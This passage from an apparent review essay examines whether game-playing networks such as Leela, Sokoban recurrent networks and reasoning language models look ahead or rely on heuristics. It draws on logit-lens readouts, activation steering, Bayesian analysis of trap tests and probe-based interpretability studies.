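Δc = Σ π(m) [ c(s, m) − c(s) ]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's readout gives to m. Late layers moved towards protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and away from creating threats.

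A trend across layers does not show what causes the failures, so they changed the activations directly, a technique called *steering*. For each property, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase Δc in the final output, averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games. They then added a multiple of that direction on every square:

h′ = h + α · N · v

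Here h is the original activation, N is the average size of activations at that layer, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. A negative α makes the network put less weight on the property.

Steering at layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats gave the best results. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles from Ruoss and colleagues, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, over 200 random splits. At a fixed strength of α = −0.5, the steered network solved 519 puzzles that the original had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate forgotten set, which was not used to choose it.

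Steering could have worked simply by making the network bolder. Bold moves tend to solve puzzles, and 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles have solutions that start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues found that steering with a property tends to work better when that property better distinguishes such moves. Three of their four safety-related properties still worked better than this relationship predicts, while the safety of the network's own king worked only slightly better than predicted.

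A more serious difficulty is that steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Those puzzles had no visible intermediate solution to recover. Steering solved a larger share of the forgotten puzzles in the same set, 62.4%, as the researchers' account predicts, but solving a puzzle this way does not by itself prove that the network had already found the answer.

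Steering at layer 2 gives better evidence. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. In those puzzles, the probability of the right move through the intermediate layers stayed close to what it was without steering, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared in the final layer. Steering therefore seems to have weakened the override rather than helped the earlier layers find a better answer. The exact mechanism behind the override is still unknown.

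### Is the training target to blame?

Leela's policy is trained to match how an MCTS distributes its visits among the moves, rather than to reproduce puzzle solutions. If that search also favoured quiet moves in these positions, the final layers would be behaving as they were trained to.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the readout after layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output was. So the training target favours the correct move, although these positions probably never appeared in the network's training.

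The last layer still improves play overall. On solved puzzles, the layer-13 readout ranks the right first move highest only 76.7% of the time, and in ordinary play it is about 600 rating points weaker than the full network. Training rewards what works on average, so a tendency that helps in most positions can survive even if it hurts in a few.

In normal use, the engine's external search corrects most of these errors. The table shows how often the engine plays the right first move in forgotten puzzles using the policy from either the final layer or layer 13.

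| Search budget (nodes) | Final-layer policy | Layer-13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The policy determines which moves the search examines first, so a low probability for the sacrifice delays its discovery. With enough search, the results of the sacrifice outweigh its low initial probability. A network that runs without an external search has no such way to correct the low probability.

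### What share of failures were forgotten?

The results on the general set make it possible to estimate how common this kind of failure is. The unsteered network failed 1,144 of the 10,000 puzzles. If F is the number of forgotten ones, the two recovery rates and the total of 519 recovered puzzles give

0.624F + 0.344(1,144 − F) = 519

The solution is F ≈ 450, or about 39% of all failures. In the remaining 61%, no layer's readout solved the puzzle.

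The 39% figure probably overestimates how often the network found the answer through look-ahead and then lost it in later layers. A puzzle counts as forgotten if any intermediate readout solves it, including early ones that favor captures. The lens may also miss solutions that the network represents in a form the policy output cannot yet read, which would lower the figure.

The look-ahead results can't be assumed to hold for these 450 puzzles, let alone the other 61%. Sandmann and colleagues limited the set of 8,648 to puzzles in which the network gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so the set includes only failures whose continuation the network could handle. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but ran the causal experiments on only one network.

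### A fourth cause of failure

A searching program can fall into a trap because its horizon is too short, its evaluator is wrong or it explores the wrong branches. Forgotten puzzles suggest a fourth cause, in which the look-ahead works but a later part of the network overrides the result. A tester who saw only the queen's retreat to c8 might conclude that the network had missed a mate in two, and could not tell that the mating move had been its top choice until the final layer.

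Treating the override as a fourth cause, separate from a faulty evaluator, is reasonable on present evidence, though a fuller account of the late layers could change that. The value output nearly always rates the position after the sacrifice higher, which is evidence against a faulty evaluator. But it does so in a separate pass, with the move already played, and nobody has shown what scores the candidate lines within a single pass, if anything does. If the late layers score those lines and mark the sacrifice down as unsafe, the evaluation is wrong and the override is not a separate cause.

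A program known to search can show how often the other three faults occur, but not this one, because it always plays the move its search ranks highest.

The override could also make a network's successes misleading. A strong tendency towards safe play would help a network leave a defended knight alone without looking ahead, but would hurt it when the right move is a sacrifice. Its apparent foresight would therefore depend on whether a trap tempts it to be greedy or cautious. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but testers could guard against the problem by including both kinds of trap.

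### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished what a system knows, its *competence*, from what it does, its *performance*. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with the distinction and argues that researchers should apply it to machines. A native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys because their motor control is poor, but they still know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support, as if it surprised them.

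Like the staring test, the logit lens is a way to look for an ability outside the usual response. By that standard, many forgotten puzzles are failures of performance rather than competence. But the comparison is imperfect, because an infant's weak motor control is separate from its understanding of gravity, whereas Leela's caution is learned chess knowledge that improves its play in most positions. If competence means the ability to choose good moves, the final layers are part of it. The distinction between competence and performance works better for the narrower question of whether the network can look ahead.

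A claim of hidden competence can also excuse any failure, since a defender can always suppose that some constraint is hiding the ability. Firestone gives an example of how to guard against this. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that the ability was missing. Such a claim about a network should likewise name the constraint and predict what happens without it. Sandmann and colleagues did this with steering, and the network then solved most of the forgotten puzzles. But steering also helped on puzzles that no layer had solved, which makes the result less decisive.

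A system may also fail to show an ability because it did not use it. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* suggests that GPT models may be able to infer what people think but do not do so spontaneously to resolve uncertainty. If so, the inference never takes place, whereas in a forgotten puzzle the network represents the winning continuation but plays something else. The two failures can look the same from the outside. Prompting a system to use its ability may help with the first, but the second requires a change to whatever overrides the continuation the network found.

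## How much should one trap result change our minds?

A network may fall into a trap because it does not look ahead, because its look-ahead is too shallow or badly evaluated, or because later layers override a good answer. How far a failure should change a tester's mind depends on how probable it was under each of these explanations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, puts this into numbers:

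posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two hypotheses before the test, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the ratio is 1, the result should not change anyone's mind, however bad the blunder looks.

### One failure and one pass

Suppose a tester thinks a network is equally likely to use heuristics or to search. The tester expects heuristics to fail a certain trap 90% of the time, and a deep search with a sound evaluator to fail it 10% of the time. (These figures are invented.) If the network fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the probability that it uses heuristics rises from 50% to 90%.

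But this compares heuristics only with the best kind of search. Suppose the tester gives 70% of the probability of search to searches that are too shallow for this trap or have a bad evaluator, and that these fail 85% of the time. The probability of failure under search is then

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.625

The ratio drops to 0.9 / 0.625 = 1.44, and the probability of heuristics rises only to 59%.

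Including weaker searches also makes a pass weaker evidence. If every search were deep and sound, a pass would favour search by 9 to 1. With the weaker searches included, networks that search pass 37.5% of the time and those that use heuristics pass 10% of the time, so a pass favours search by 3.75 to 1 and raises the probability of search to 79%.

| Hypothesis | Before the test | After a failure | After a pass |
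|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | 50% | 59% | 21% |
| Shallow or badly evaluated search | 35% | 39% | 22% |
| Deep, sound search | 15% | 2% | 57% |

The failure is strong evidence against a deep, sound search, lowering its probability from 15% to 2%, but it is weak evidence about whether the network searches at all.

A pass looks more informative than a failure here only because the tester assumed that heuristics almost always fail. Suppose instead that 40% of the plausible heuristics include a rule that happens to avoid the trap, and that these pass 90% of the time. Heuristics overall then pass 42% of the time, more often than search does. A pass now *lowers* the probability of search slightly, to 47%, and a failure raises it to 52%. So a tester who cannot estimate how many heuristics would avoid the trap does not know whether a pass makes search more or less likely.

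### Why a hundred traps may count as one

If a network fails a hundred traps and each failure has a ratio of 1.44, multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 7 × 10^15 to 1 in favour of heuristics. Multiplying is valid only if, under each hypothesis, failing one trap doesn't make failing the next more likely, which is rarely true of similar traps. A two-ply search that misses a fourth-ply refutation in one trap will miss it in the other ninety-nine, and a network without the relevant rule will also fail them all. Once the network has failed one trap, we should expect it to fail the rest under either hypothesis, so the later failures add almost no evidence. In the extreme case, where one failure guarantees the rest, the ratio for all hundred failures together is still 1.44.

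A more careful tester might treat the three hypotheses in the table separately and assume independence only within each. A hundred failures would then favour heuristics by more than 400 to 1. But that ratio depends almost entirely on the gap between the tester's guessed failure rates, 90% for heuristics and 85% for weak searches. If weak searches fail 95% of the time, the same hundred failures favour *search* by about 150 to 1. Many similar traps can measure a network's failure rate precisely, but they cannot show what rate to expect from each mechanism. Varying the tactics is better because a network would then need a different rule for each.

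### Designs that raise the ratio

Tests are more informative when search and heuristics predict different patterns of results. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2025) calls for this kind of testing for AI agents, including methods that recover decision strategies from sequences of actions and environments that isolate differences in behaviour. Five designs are particularly useful for traps.

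| Design | Search predicts | Heuristics predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps graded by depth | Success down to some depth, then a sharp drop | Success depends on familiarity more than depth | Deeper traps may also be less familiar |
| Twins in which the refutation works in only one | Different moves in the two positions | The same move in both | A simple visible feature may distinguish the twins |
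| More computation for the same system | Fewer failures caused by a short horizon | Little change | Extra computation can help in other ways |
| Controls of equal strength with known mechanisms | Errors like those of a known searcher | Errors like those of a known rule-follower | Learned systems may resemble neither |
| Changed goals or rules | Moves that suit the change | Old habits persist | The system needs a way to take in the change |

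*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a phone game whose puzzles require different depths of planning. Players trace a path through a grid to collect every gem without passing through the same point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some grids, but in others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to plan between two and eight gems ahead.

Testing traps at different depths is most informative when the tester predicts the search horizon in advance. Suppose a network passes traps at depths of 2 and 4 plies and fails at 6 and 8. A four-ply search that behaves as predicted on 90% of traps would produce this pattern 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Heuristics that pass each trap half the time would produce it 6% of the time, so the pattern is about 10 times as likely under search. If the tester had instead considered horizons of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 plies equally likely,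 the pattern's probability under search would be 16%, making it only 2.6 times as likely as under heuristics.

A tester could take the queen-and-knight position in which a quiet black move traps the queen, and make a twin by moving one white pawn so that the queen can escape. A player that searches deeply enough should take the knight only in the twin. The tester should count a pair as solved only if the network gets both positions right. A player that never takes the knight is right in half of the positions but solves no pairs, and one that decides by coin toss whether to take it solves a quarter of the pairs on average. The difference between the twins must also be hard to detect without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues used a weaker network to check this for the altered boards in their patching experiments.

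Testers can give some systems more computation and see whether they do better. KataGo escapes some traps when it has more visits, and some Sokoban networks solve more levels when they get extra steps to compute before moving. Testers cannot do this with Leela's network, which always makes a single pass.

A control in a trap test should be about as strong as the system being tested, because a much stronger search would pass traps that a weak one fails. Ideally the test has two controls, one known to search and one known not to. Their failure rates can then replace guesses such as 0.9 and 0.85.

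Tests that change the goal or rules are easier to run on language models than on chess networks, because a tester can tell a language model that, for example, pawns may no longer capture queens.

### When a failure refutes a claim

One failure can refute the claim that a network runs a particular search, if the claim specifies the search's depth and evaluator. For example, the claim might be that the network searches every line to four plies, scores the final positions with Shannon's piece values, and plays the move with the highest score. When Black can win the queen on the fourth ply, this search always rejects capturing the knight. If the network captures it, the claim is false.

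Someone who still believes that the network searches can reply that it looks only three plies ahead. This new claim predicts that the network should fall into other traps whose refutation comes on the fourth ply and avoid those where it comes on the second. A claim can also allow for occasional mistakes. If a network using the specified search should fail on only 1% of such traps, and one using heuristics on 90%, a single failure favours heuristics by 90 to 1.

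If we claim only that a network searches, we can't predict whether it will pass a given trap, because some search is always bad enough to fail it. Similarly, a pass can refute a specified rule, but not the general claim that the network uses heuristics.

### Fitting search models to human moves

Researchers have used explicit claims of this kind to study how people plan. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues had people play four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, but its rules are simple enough for researchers to write programs that imitate how people play.

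Their main program scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It then builds a tree of continuations, repeatedly extending the line that looks best for both sides and discarding moves that look much worse than the best one. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random noise to the scores and sometimes leaves out a pattern. For each participant, the researchers adjusted ten settings so that the program was as likely as possible to make that person's moves. They then tested it on moves they had not used to choose the settings.

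This method gets evidence from every move, not just from traps. If a search program gives a player's move a probability of 0.4 and a program without search gives it 0.3, the ratio is only 1.33. Twenty such moves give a ratio of about 315 if the moves are independent under each program.

Van Opheusden and colleagues compared their program with 22 alternatives. The "no tree" version chooses moves like the greedy player, while others use MCTS or search every line to a fixed depth. The researchers concluded that a program needs tree search, pattern scores and lapses of attention to predict people's choices well. In one position where the predictions differed sharply, the "no tree" program preferred a losing move, and the main program preferred a move that draws, but only through a forced sequence of ten moves. For some tests, the researchers selected positions in which a player's choice would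 reveal the most about the program's settings.

The estimated planning depth was between four and six moves, and it increased by about a quarter of a move per session over five sessions of practice. The program also predicted data it had not been fitted to. The squares it searched correlated with where people looked (0.54 on average), and its predicted response times correlated with the real ones (0.35 on average).

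The researchers also tested time limits of 5, 10 and 20 seconds per move. With more time, people planned further ahead by the program's estimate, but they did not play better, possibly because they overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit. A tester who recorded only wins and losses would have concluded that the extra time did not change how people planned.

The method has several limits:

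- *The depth estimate depends on the program.* The program stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice has settled. A version that stops sooner gives lower estimates. Four to six moves is also more than participants themselves reported.
- *People may use patterns the program lacks.* Van Opheusden and colleagues found the link between skill and depth in every alternative program where they could test it, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out extra patterns.
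- *A good fit is relative.* The program predicted 40.8% of the left-out moves in games between people. This is far better than chance, but it is hard to judge without knowing how predictable people are. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* uses neural networks to estimate that upper limit.
- *The result may not apply to beginners.* *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a shallower program with one based on the 2023 work, which searches to a depth of about five, and concludes that people reason about unfamiliar games with quick, shallow simulation.

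Missing patterns would be an even bigger problem if researchers applied the method to a neural network. A chess network may have learned thousands of heuristics that nobody has written down. If the "no tree" program has only a handful of them, the search program may predict the network's moves better simply because calculation gives the same answers as the missing heuristics. The comparison can show which program fits best, but not whether any of them chooses moves the way the network does.

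### Do language models use the lines they write out?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. When they play a game, this text often includes possible moves and replies, so testers have more evidence than the final move alone. Any search could happen partly in the text and partly inside the network.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, applied a version of van Opheusden and colleagues' method to language models playing the same four-in-a-row game. They used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 pieces of reasoning text from 14 models into trees of the moves mentioned. The average maximum depth of each model's trees ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 plies, which is less than the estimate for people, though the two figures come from different procedures.

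They then compared ways of predicting the final move from the tree. The "full-tree" program scores the end of each line and works backwards by minimax. The "myopic" program scores only the position immediately after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the line. The myopic program predicted every language model's moves better. When only one program was right, it was the myopic program 1,236 times and the full-tree program 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the opposite for people.

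Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the reasoning text from three language models and had each choose again. Without the paragraphs about the chosen move, the models switched to another move in 32%, 39% and 60% of cases. When they put back only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the rates fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lines as well lowered the rates by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

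This is good evidence that the choices depend little on the *written* deeper lines, but it does not show that the models never look ahead. A paragraph about the immediate consequences may contain a judgment that a deeper line helped produce, and the network may work out some consequences internally when it reads the shortened text.

The results also suggest how a language model might avoid traps without looking ahead. Under the myopic program, language models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats tended to win more games. A player who treats an opponent's three in a row as dangerous will block it without considering the opponent's next move, just as a player can save the queen by following a rule about defended pieces.

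One of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote out larger trees and won more games when it played at the higher of two levels of reasoning effort. But across all the models, those that considered more candidate moves won more often, and depth made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for the number of moves considered. So more computation may improve play because the model considers more options rather than because it looks further ahead.

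### Go problems with known searchers as controls

In a life-and-death problem in Go, the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. These problems are often traps, because a natural-looking move fails against the right reply. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 600 such problems at three levels, with solutions averaging about 3, 7 and 12 moves. In one version the models chose from four possible first moves, and in the other they had to find the move themselves. The paper also tested plain MCTS and KataGo, which are both known to search, with 200 playouts or visits per problem.

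| Player | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 / 65 | 40 / 21 | 33 / 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52 / 28 | 28 / 11 | 34 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 / 16 | 24 / 7 | 32 / 6 |
| Plain MCTS | 33 / 5 | 32 / 1 | 22 / 1 |
| KataGo | 97 / 49 | 75 / 46 | 58 / 43 |

*Percentage of correct first moves, with four options / without options*

Plain MCTS certainly searches, yet it solved only 1% of the medium problems without options. The probability of failing one of these problems is therefore 0.99 for plain MCTS and 0.54 for KataGo. If a player using only heuristics would fail 95% of them, a failure is 1.8 times as likely from that player as from one that searches like KataGo, but very slightly less likely than from plain MCTS. The 95% is a guess, because the benchmark has no control known to play by heuristics alone. The researchers tried Logos, a language model trained on KataGo's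 games, but left it out of the scores because it tended to carry on as if playing a whole game.

The version with options supplies the candidate moves, which a searching system would otherwise have to generate. A model that does well only with options may therefore be able to compare moves but not find them. However, some drop without options is inevitable, because guessing gives about 25% with four options and far less without them. Several of the scores with options on the medium and hard problems are close to 25%, so we can learn little from them. KataGo's score on the easy problems also falls from 97% with options to 49% without them. This may be partly because KataGo plays to win the whole game and prefers a move elsewhere on the board, which would be a difference in goals rather than a failure to search. Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

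They also scored the reasoning text itself. Their measure of search efficiency is

100 × [ 0.5(1 − W) + 0.3F + 0.2(1 − R) ]

where W is the share of the tree spent on wrong first moves, F is 1 if the model considers the correct move first and 0 otherwise, and R measures how late the correct move appears. The researchers found that this score tracks accuracy more closely than a measure based on the length of the text. But the formula already uses the correct answer, so a close relationship is partly built in. A model that names the right move at once and considers nothing else scores 100 without comparing any moves. A model that examines four moves equally thoroughly and comes to the correct one last scores only 17.5. The measure shows how quickly a model concentrates on the right move, which recognition can do as well as search.

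In a small test, models often changed their move when the same problem was presented differently. Each model saw ten problems in their original form, rotated by 180 degrees, mirrored, and with the colours swapped. None of these changes affects the tactics. After the researchers translated the answers back to the original board, the models' moves matched their original answers in 60% of the rotated problems, 64% of the mirrored ones and 78% of those with swapped colours. Averaging over such versions can reduce random errors, but the versions are not separate traps.

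The researchers also read a sample of wrong answers. The most common errors were in the search itself, such as never examining the correct move or accepting a line without considering the opponent's best reply. But some models lost track of coordinates or captured stones, and a few misread the board from the start. A model can search the wrong position perfectly and still fail, so testers should exclude these failures before drawing conclusions about search.

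### Failures that carry no information

A well-known dispute about language models is about whether some of their failures were informative at all. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually larger. In one of these, Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on larger ones. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they had room for more. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

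*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blames the design of the tests, arguing that some answers ran into output limits, that some puzzles had no solution, and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. Its acknowledgements credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check the main points.

**Output limits.** Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the main models could write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). If each move takes 10 tokens, they can write 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). Any system that has to write out every move within this limit will fail with 13 disks, whether it searches or not, so the likelihood ratio for that failure is 1. The limit does not explain failures on much smaller puzzles, such as one with eight disks, which takes only 255 moves.

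**Unsolvable puzzles.** In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs. This is a version of the older jealous husbands problem, which has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that size. A perfect search would fail these puzzles too, so the ratio is again 1.

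**Solution length.** Tower of Hanoi can take many moves, but it needs no look-ahead. The solver can alternate between moving the smallest disk in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A long Tower of Hanoi puzzle therefore tests whether a model can follow a procedure without making a mistake. Another of the puzzles, Checker Jumping, is closer to a trap. The solver has to swap two sets of checkers that cannot move backwards, so a natural early move can leave the checkers stuck. With five checkers on each side, the solution takes only 35 moves, but failing to find it is more relevant to look-ahead than failing a much longer Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

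*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends accepting solutions in more than one form, to separate understanding a method from carrying it out. For example, the model could write a short program that prints the moves, which would avoid the output limit. For Tower of Hanoi, though, this task would mostly test whether the model knows a famous algorithm, so success would not be evidence of look-ahead.

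The criticisms weaken the conclusion of Shojaee and colleagues but do not show that the models were searching. The models they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are well over a year old, and no one seems to have published scores for current models on the same four puzzles. The Go results are more recent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 19% on the hard problems without options does not reliably indicate what newer models can do.

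## Which internal evidence separates search from heuristics?

The most useful internal evidence shows that a network represents several possible plans, scores them by where they lead and acts on the one that scores best. Evidence that a network represents its future moves is not enough, because a rule that picks a whole route from the layout of the board could produce the same representation. Researchers have come closest to showing all three steps in recurrent networks that play Sokoban.

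In Sokoban, the player walks a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Many levels are traps, because pushing a box to the nearest target looks like progress but blocks another box. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid.

### Planning-like behaviour without a planner

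Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and solving levels and a small penalty for each step. They gave it no search algorithm and no model of the rules. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it carries a hidden state of activations from one step of the game to the next. Their main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, and they call each run a *tick*.

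They judged planning by behaviour alone, reasoning that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to think. The network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version. When they trained it on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, while the gap for the smaller version was 33.5 points. They also made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it extra ticks but no new information. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%.

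Good general rules could explain the results with new levels and small training sets. A ResNet, which has no hidden state to carry over, also solved 96% of the new easy levels. The gain from extra computation is more interesting, and later networks of the same design also show it. The table gives solve rates from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, without and with six extra steps at the start.

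| Network | Easy levels | Medium levels | Hard levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, three layers and three ticks | 99.3% / 99.7% | 76.6% / 81.3% | 42.8% / 49.7% |
| Recurrent, one layer and one tick | 89.4% / 92.6% | 28.1% / 33.9% | 7.8% / 9.8% |
| ResNet | 97.9% | 59.4% | 26.2% |

However, extra ticks, like extra layers in a chess network, could also help a heuristic, because much of the information in these recurrent networks spreads only one square at a time.

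Guez and colleagues asked what we should say about a network that imitates a planning process almost perfectly, and preferred a definition of planning that would not exclude it. That is reasonable if we care only about what the network can do, but to find out whether it searches, we have to examine its internal computation.

### Extra time and the habit of pacing

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network and studied what the extra steps change. In one level, the network without extra steps first pushes box C one square right. It then tries to push box A to its target and blocks the route for box B, which makes the level unsolvable. With six extra steps, it pushes A first and solves the level. So whether the same network falls into a trap can depend on how much it computes before moving.

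More generally, when the network needs the extra steps to solve a level, it puts the first box on a target about four steps too early without them. However, the average gain shrinks slightly beyond 16 extra steps, and the network solves one level with up to 16 extra steps but fails it with 32 or more.

Without any prompting, the network sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, although every step costs reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles in medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. Several experiments suggest that the cycles serve as extra computing time:

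- Six forced steps of standing still removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of motionless steps, the network then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- Networks that paid less for standing still than for moving learned to stand still more often, while the total number of steps in cycles, including motionless ones, stayed roughly constant.
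- A probe that reads future box pushes from the hidden state did worse at the start of a cycle than at the same point in other levels, but then improved faster.

The probe's F1, a score lowered by both missed moves and false alarms, was 51% at the start of cycles and 68% in the comparison levels. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them.

The researchers call the pacing purposeful, and their results show that the plan improves while the network paces and that training favours the habit. But the network might pace only because no route is yet strong enough to trigger a push. A probe for whether the network was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, so the network may not represent that it is pacing.

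### Reading a plan and editing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a network forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, or "never" if the event won't happen. Each probe takes as input the 32 activations that one layer holds for the square and has only 160 parameters, too few to solve the level by itself. Probes trained on the board instead of the activations did far worse.

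The answers form a map of arrows, which usually link boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues designed levels in which to watch the arrows change from tick to tick. In one level, the arrows at first lead a box down a corridor, the shortest way to a target. But the box would block the corridor, and the player could not get behind it to push it further. Over the next few ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route that works. The probes show that the network first planned to use the corridor, which a trap test would miss because it would record only that the network avoided it.

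A few striking examples can't show how often this happens. The researchers also gave the network five extra steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 levels and found that the probes' F1 rose steadily on average. This shows that the plan improves with more computation, but a plan can become more accurate by gaining missing pieces, without the network rejecting any alternative.

To test whether the network uses the plan, they edited it by steering, which means adding a probe's vector for a given answer to the activations at a square. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the vector for the direction that leads along it. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes. They used 200 levels of each type, made by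 rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

| Layer edited | Player's route: trained probe / control | Box's route: trained probe / control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

*Share of levels that the network solved by the long route after the edit*

In their illustrated examples, Bush and colleagues marked only the first square of the long route, but the arrows moved to the rest of the route too. This suggests that the edit changed the plan, not just the next step.

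They also linked the plans to the benefit of extra computation. Every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, they measured how well the probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the network solved when given five extra computation steps. The two measures were strongly correlated. This correlation alone is modest evidence, because most abilities improve early in training and could rise together without one causing another.

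Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits in hard standard levels. Changing the direction of a box push worked in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they required only one of the alternative directions that avoided an obvious dead end to work. Edits that would have pushed a box into a dead end often failed, which may mean that the network checks pushes before making them. But the researchers edited only one square at a time, leaving the old plan in the neighbouring squares, and they suggest that this conflict may explain some of the failures.

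### How the network extends, compares and drops routes

Probes can show what a plan contains without showing how the network produced it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, four of the same researchers traced that process through the network's weights. The network's hidden state has 96 *channels*, each a grid with one activation per square of the board. They classified 59 as *path channels*, which hold future moves. Strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel, for instance, means a box on that square will go right.

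The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. Weights that respond to the board activate squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights pass the activation on to the next square, which extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. A wall produces negative activation. If a route runs into the wall, the negative values spread back along it and weaken it, so that another route can take over.
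4. Where a box could go in more than one direction, each direction suppresses the others until the strongest wins.

The researchers tested the competition in a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, and the slightly stronger one soon shut off the other. When they removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

In 512 levels, the researchers tested how the network drops routes. They looked for moments when activation on a route fell by more than half after activation on a neighbouring square had turned negative, then made the negative value positive. This prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in channels that hold distant moves, but in only 48.9% in channels that hold moves in the near future. They think the second figure is lower because negative values also have other functions in those channels, including suppressing rival directions.

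Another experiment tested how routes compete, using a level with routes of length 7 and 13 and a hidden state set so that each route was two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. So it favours a route that connects early and strongly, whatever its length. In ordinary levels a short route usually connects first, so the network appears to count steps.

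The way the network chooses a route for a single box meets the definition of search, because it generates more than one candidate route, its scores depend on whether a candidate reaches a target or a wall, and the candidates compete. The evaluation is crude, but many programs that certainly search also use crude evaluations.

The case is much weaker for the order in which the network moves the boxes, and that order decides the outcome of many Sokoban traps, including the one with boxes A, B and C. The researchers cannot yet explain how the network switches between boxes. They also report that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change the chosen route for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a simple level in which the network never stops trying to put two boxes on the same target.

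### A failure that the mechanism explains

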